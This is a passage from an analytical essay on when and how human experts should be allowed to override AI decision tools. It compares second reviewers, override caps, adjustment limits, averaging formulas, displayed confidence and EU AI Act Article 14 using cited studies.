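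Feedback could also backfire, as in the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments, where people who saw the model's errors became less willing to use it. But they saw only 10 or 15 cases, and totals over hundreds of overrides might make single errors less vivid. A report that covers only observed outcomes can also mislead. A bail judge who sees outcomes only for the defendants she released might become stricter without becoming more accurate.

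Training could correct experts' self-ratings more quickly. An expert would answer a set of test cases, guess her own score and the model's, and then learn both scores. Caplin and colleagues found that AI helped people more when they judged their own ability accurately, which is a reason to try such training, though Sieck and Arkes found overconfidence hard to reduce.

Asking people to reflect doesn't seem to be enough. In an experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), users had to enter their confidence in their own answer and estimate the AI's confidence in its suggestion. Their ratings of the AI's accuracy barely changed (p = 0.592), and their trust in it fell slightly, possibly because they found the two kinds of confidence hard to compare. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether decisions improved. People also need to see the correct answers to learn whether their confidence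 was justified.

### Written reasons and second reviewers

Software can prompt an expert to type a reason before it accepts an override. This should help most with careless or inconsistent overrides, like those of the ear specialists who at first agreed with the AI and three months later gave a different answer. The typed reason also records any private information the expert used. The prompt will do less to stop a confident expert, who can usually think of a reason.

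Requiring a written reason also makes overriding slower than accepting, so a hurried doctor may let a wrong output through. The override rate would fall, but some of the lost overrides would have been useful. Asking for reasons on a random sample of accepted outputs too would reduce this difference in time.

Another option is to require a second person to approve overrides. The Allegheny County staff who resisted wrong scores needed a supervisor's approval, which suggests that this requirement doesn't have to prevent useful overrides. But a supervisor who sees both answers may simply side with the colleague or the machine.

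In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person breaks the tie when the first disagrees with the AI. The second person hasn't seen the AI's advice, so their opinion is independent. The earlier test compared this procedure with the AI alone, and the new study compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

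The researchers used 10 sets of data, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake reviews and predicting rearrest. The second-person procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The gain came from how the two arrangements settled disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | One person decides after seeing the AI's advice | A second person breaks the tie |
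|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases): final answer right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases): final answer right | 80% | 47% |
| Selectivity (1.6 needed to match the AI alone) | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The selectivity figures are calculated from the rows above them. The second person caught fewer of the AI's errors but rejected far fewer of its correct answers, perhaps because she had no earlier answer to defend. On these rounded figures, the procedure roughly matches the AI alone on average, while a single person with advice falls about 3.5 points short. So the procedure removes most of the harm from overrides but does not make people and AI together much better than the AI alone.

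Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-breaks by pairing answers that people had given on their own. A real second reviewer would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and that could change her judgment. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did worse than some forms of explained AI advice on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

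Reviewing experts' decisions can lead to more harmful overrides if the experts worry about seeming to depend on a machine. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with such concerns followed the AI 4.5 points less often, and their performance fell by 3.3%. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but when they overrode it, their answers were right only about 25% of the time. A hospital that shows colleagues how often each doctor accepts the AI's answer might therefore encourage harmful overrides.

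### Capping the number of overrides

A cap on overrides limits the damage from harmful ones, whatever their cause. If a doctor may override the AI in at most 2% of cases, her accuracy can't fall more than 2 percentage points below that of the AI alone. Whether the cap helps further depends on which overrides she gives up.

The doctor in the earlier example made 40 useful and 50 harmful overrides in 1,000 cases, plus 10 that swapped one wrong answer for another. If the hospital limits her to 50 overrides and she gives up half of each kind, she keeps 20 useful and 25 harmful ones, and her net loss falls from 10 correct answers to 5. If she instead keeps the 50 she feels surest about, she might keep 30 useful and 15 harmful ones, for a net gain of 15 correct answers. The limit can help in this way even if she is overconfident, as long as she is right more often when she feels surer.

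In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, a caseworker has *K* overrides for *T* decisions and sees how much good an override would do in the current case. She should use one only if that gain is at least as large as the value of saving it for later. With one override and two cases left, that value is the average gain she can expect from using it in the last case.

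Suppose an override would do no good in half of all cases. In one office, it would gain 8 points of welfare in each remaining case. The average gain is 4 points, and the caseworker should use her override at the first opportunity because no later gain would be larger. In another office, nine out of ten of the possible gains are worth 2 points and the tenth is worth 62. The average is still 4, but she should pass over the small gains and wait for the rare large one. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, the best rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the gains, because multiplying every gain by ten also makes waiting ten times as valuable.

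The researchers did not test a cap. Their model assumes that the caseworker knows the gain exactly and that overriding never does harm, which leaves out the mistakes an overconfident expert makes. Their data come from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, before caseworkers used a formal scoring tool, so they inferred a standard rule from past placements. The odds that a placement departed from this rule were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. The researchers say staffing and intake schedules could explain this pattern. But if people do spend overrides early, a monthly cap would leave patients at the end of the month with less protection.

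### Small changes and averages

An organisation can also limit the size of each change to a system's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between its forecasts and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

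The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference to whether participants chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 online participants, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, while 71% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. People may therefore use a model they would otherwise reject if they have a small amount of control over it.

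A third experiment gave 818 people two rounds of 10 forecasts each. These were the average errors in the second round, by the method people chose:

| Method | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

Limited adjustment did better than free adjustment, but it wasn't significantly better than the model alone (p = 0.33). People chose their own method in this round, so the differences may partly reflect which people chose each method. In the first round, when Dietvorst and colleagues assigned methods at random, the model alone was significantly more accurate than free adjustment, and limited adjustment fell in between. Allowing small changes helps mainly by persuading people to use the model at all, so a hospital whose doctors already see the AI's output in every case would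 gain less.

Practice with a model people can adjust may also correct overplacement. Among people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use the model alone in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use it unchanged. But the unchanged group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen their own errors.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not test professional forecasters, and they warn that tight limits may lower accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. In Meehl's example of the professor in a hip cast, a sociologist who could change the model's 84% prediction by only 10 points would still have to give him a 74% chance of going to the movies.

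A formula can average the expert's estimate with the AI's, using fixed weights. The expert gives her estimate first and no longer decides how far to move toward the AI's. This addresses experts' tendency to give the AI too little weight and to change that weight from day to day. The formula can also correct for overconfidence without anyone having to persuade her that she is overconfident. If she is right in only 85% of the cases where she says she is 95% sure, the formula can treat her 95% as 85%.

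Combining the expert's and the AI's estimates with set weights has the best prospect of beating the AI alone, as the optimal combination of predictions did in Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study. That result was calculated, so it doesn't show how a hospital would fare in practice. The hospital would need past cases with known answers to set the weights and would have to reset them whenever the AI changed. Experts might also take less care if they knew their estimate counted for only a small share of the result, such as a fifth.

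Averaging also gives too little weight to decisive facts. If the sociologist puts the professor's chance at 1% and the formula gives her estimate a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is still 67%.

### Override rights for people with a good record

A hospital could allow overrides only by doctors whose past overrides have mostly been right, and have the others refer their disagreements with the AI to a colleague. The hospital wouldn't need to know why a doctor overrides badly. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm, which suggests that some people should be allowed to override. They also found that experience didn't distinguish those judges from the rest, so seniority is probably a poor basis for granting that right.

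Luck can seriously distort a short record of overrides. Suppose 50 doctors each have a 45% chance of being correct whenever they override the AI on a yes-or-no question. After 20 overrides each, about 12 of them will have been correct more often than not by chance. After 400 each, only about one will. A hospital that granted the right to override after 20 overrides would give it to many doctors who shouldn't have it. Doctors who lose that right also stop adding to their record, unless the hospital keeps asking what they would have decided.

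Berger and colleagues tested a related idea by sorting people into thirds according to their accuracy without AI. Compared with giving people advice, using a tie-breaker from the top third raised accuracy by 17 points when the first person was a weak performer and by 5.6 points when that person was a strong one. A tie-breaker from the bottom third slightly lowered accuracy. The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to sort people and to score the procedure. The results still support using senior specialists as second reviewers, since a hospital would need them in only a minority of cases.

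Override rights can also depend on the type of case. For example, the company in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment could let its merchants override the tool only for products with growing sales, where they did better than the tool.

### Displaying the AI's confidence

If an AI displays a confidence level with each answer, experts could accept the high-confidence answers and check the low-confidence ones. Two recent studies that seem to test this did not measure whether displaying confidence improved experts' decisions.

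In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and the models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one score, picked at random, without being told that the other model disagreed. The experiment therefore tests how arbitrary differences between models affect decisions, not how officers respond to seeing a model's uncertainty.

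Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still be substantial because only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores were admitted. The experiment can't show whether officers gave the scores little weight or used them but ignored small differences.

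The study also can't show whether the admissions officers were right to resist the models, which used the university's past decisions to predict whom it would admit. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the researchers could not measure whether accuracy changed. The result suggests that adding a confidence figure might not change much where experts already treat a score as one input among many.

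Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a framework based partly on confidence cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. The number looks impressive, but no clinician made any of these overrides. The researchers had a language model diagnose 6,689 cardiovascular cases from old hospital records and rate its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then combined that confidence, the length of the diagnosis and its similarity to the diagnosis in the record:

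score = *w*<sub>c</sub> × confidence + *w*<sub>s</sub> × similarity + *w*<sub>l</sub> × length.

The score's weights and pass mark depended on the model's own rating of how clear its reasoning was. The researchers counted an override whenever the score fell below the pass mark. The override rate was 33.29% after they adjusted the formula and refined the model. A pass mark of zero would have cut the rate to 0% without changing any diagnosis.

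The formula could also accept bad diagnoses. For reasoning that the model rated as clear, the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pass mark was 0.55. A diagnosis with full confidence and a similarity of 0.1 to the recorded one would score at least 0.67 and pass. The formula also needs the recorded diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't have when a new patient arrives.

Even if real clinicians had made the overrides, the drop from 88 to 33 per 100 cases wouldn't show that decisions improved. On yes-or-no questions, it could add 55 correct answers per 100 cases or remove 55, depending on which overrides stopped. Yu and colleagues cite a breast-cancer study in which high confidence scores increased clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which hurt their accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions.

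### The case for a free right to override

Letting experts override freely can be justified even if it lowers average accuracy, because an AI may fail on cases unlike those it learned from, and tests on familiar cases won't show this. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients have an unfamiliar condition, and that the AI would be right on 8 of them and a doctor on 16. Letting the doctor decide those cases would give 8 more correct answers. The professors in Yi and colleagues' ear-disease study lost 53 correct answers per 1,000 cases by overriding the AI on ordinary cases. If a right to override freely had both effects, it would be worthwhile only if errors on unfamiliar cases were more than six times as serious as errors on ordinary ones. A hospital could avoid most of this loss by letting doctors override freely only on cases that its software flags as unusual. Yu and colleagues suggest forcing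 a manual review of such cases.

Overriding an AI to guard against a rare but severe error can be worthwhile even if the override is usually wrong. A hospital should therefore restrict only overrides away from the safer choice. This protection works only if people notice the severe errors, and Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations. Frequent overrides on routine cases do nothing to prevent rare disasters, so the JAMA essay's warning about physicians who check AI applies more to routine second-guessing than to a doctor who steps in once a month.

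An expert may also have aims that the model lacks, such as respecting a patient's wishes. Lower accuracy is not a reason to prevent these overrides, but people can also bring in bad aims. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which child-welfare workers sent Black and white children's cases for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone. They also describe Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Where the aim is legitimate, the organisation can stop the expert from changing the forecast but let them decide what to do. The dermatologist would have to accept the model's 8% chance of melanoma, but she could still remove the mole.

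Berger and colleagues point out that human experts can be held accountable, unlike algorithms. A doctor can hardly be held responsible for an output she couldn't change, so a hospital that caps overrides or averages opinions by formula should accept more of the responsibility itself. That might also reduce the overrides doctors make to avoid blame. But doctors who are no longer responsible for the result may stop looking for the AI's mistakes.

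### What Article 14 protects

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

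The article directs overseers to stay aware of automation bias but doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice. It protects the power to override, but it doesn't require organisations to give that power to every user or to let people use it without explaining why. Oversight that exists only on paper can also do harm. Lee and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that governments have repeatedly used oversight requirements to justify algorithms without fixing the algorithms' underlying problems.

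The measures differ in how much of this power they leave with the expert:

| Measure | Can the expert stop a plainly wrong output? |
|---|---|
| Feedback, training, displayed confidence | Yes |
| Written reason | Yes, after a short delay |
| Second reviewer | Only if the reviewer agrees |
| Cap on overrides | Until she has used them up |
| Small changes only | No, unless the error is small |
| Averaging by formula | Only in part |
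| Rights based on past results | Only if she holds the right |

A strict cap, a small limit on changes or an average that nobody can reverse would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 unless someone else could step in immediately. Restricting override rights to some people seems easier to defend if one of them is available for every case. A hospital could also combine a strict rule for ordinary disagreements with an emergency exception that any doctor may use, and review each use afterwards. If the exceptions were wrong too often, given the severity of the errors, the hospital could tighten the conditions without removing anyone's power to stop the system.
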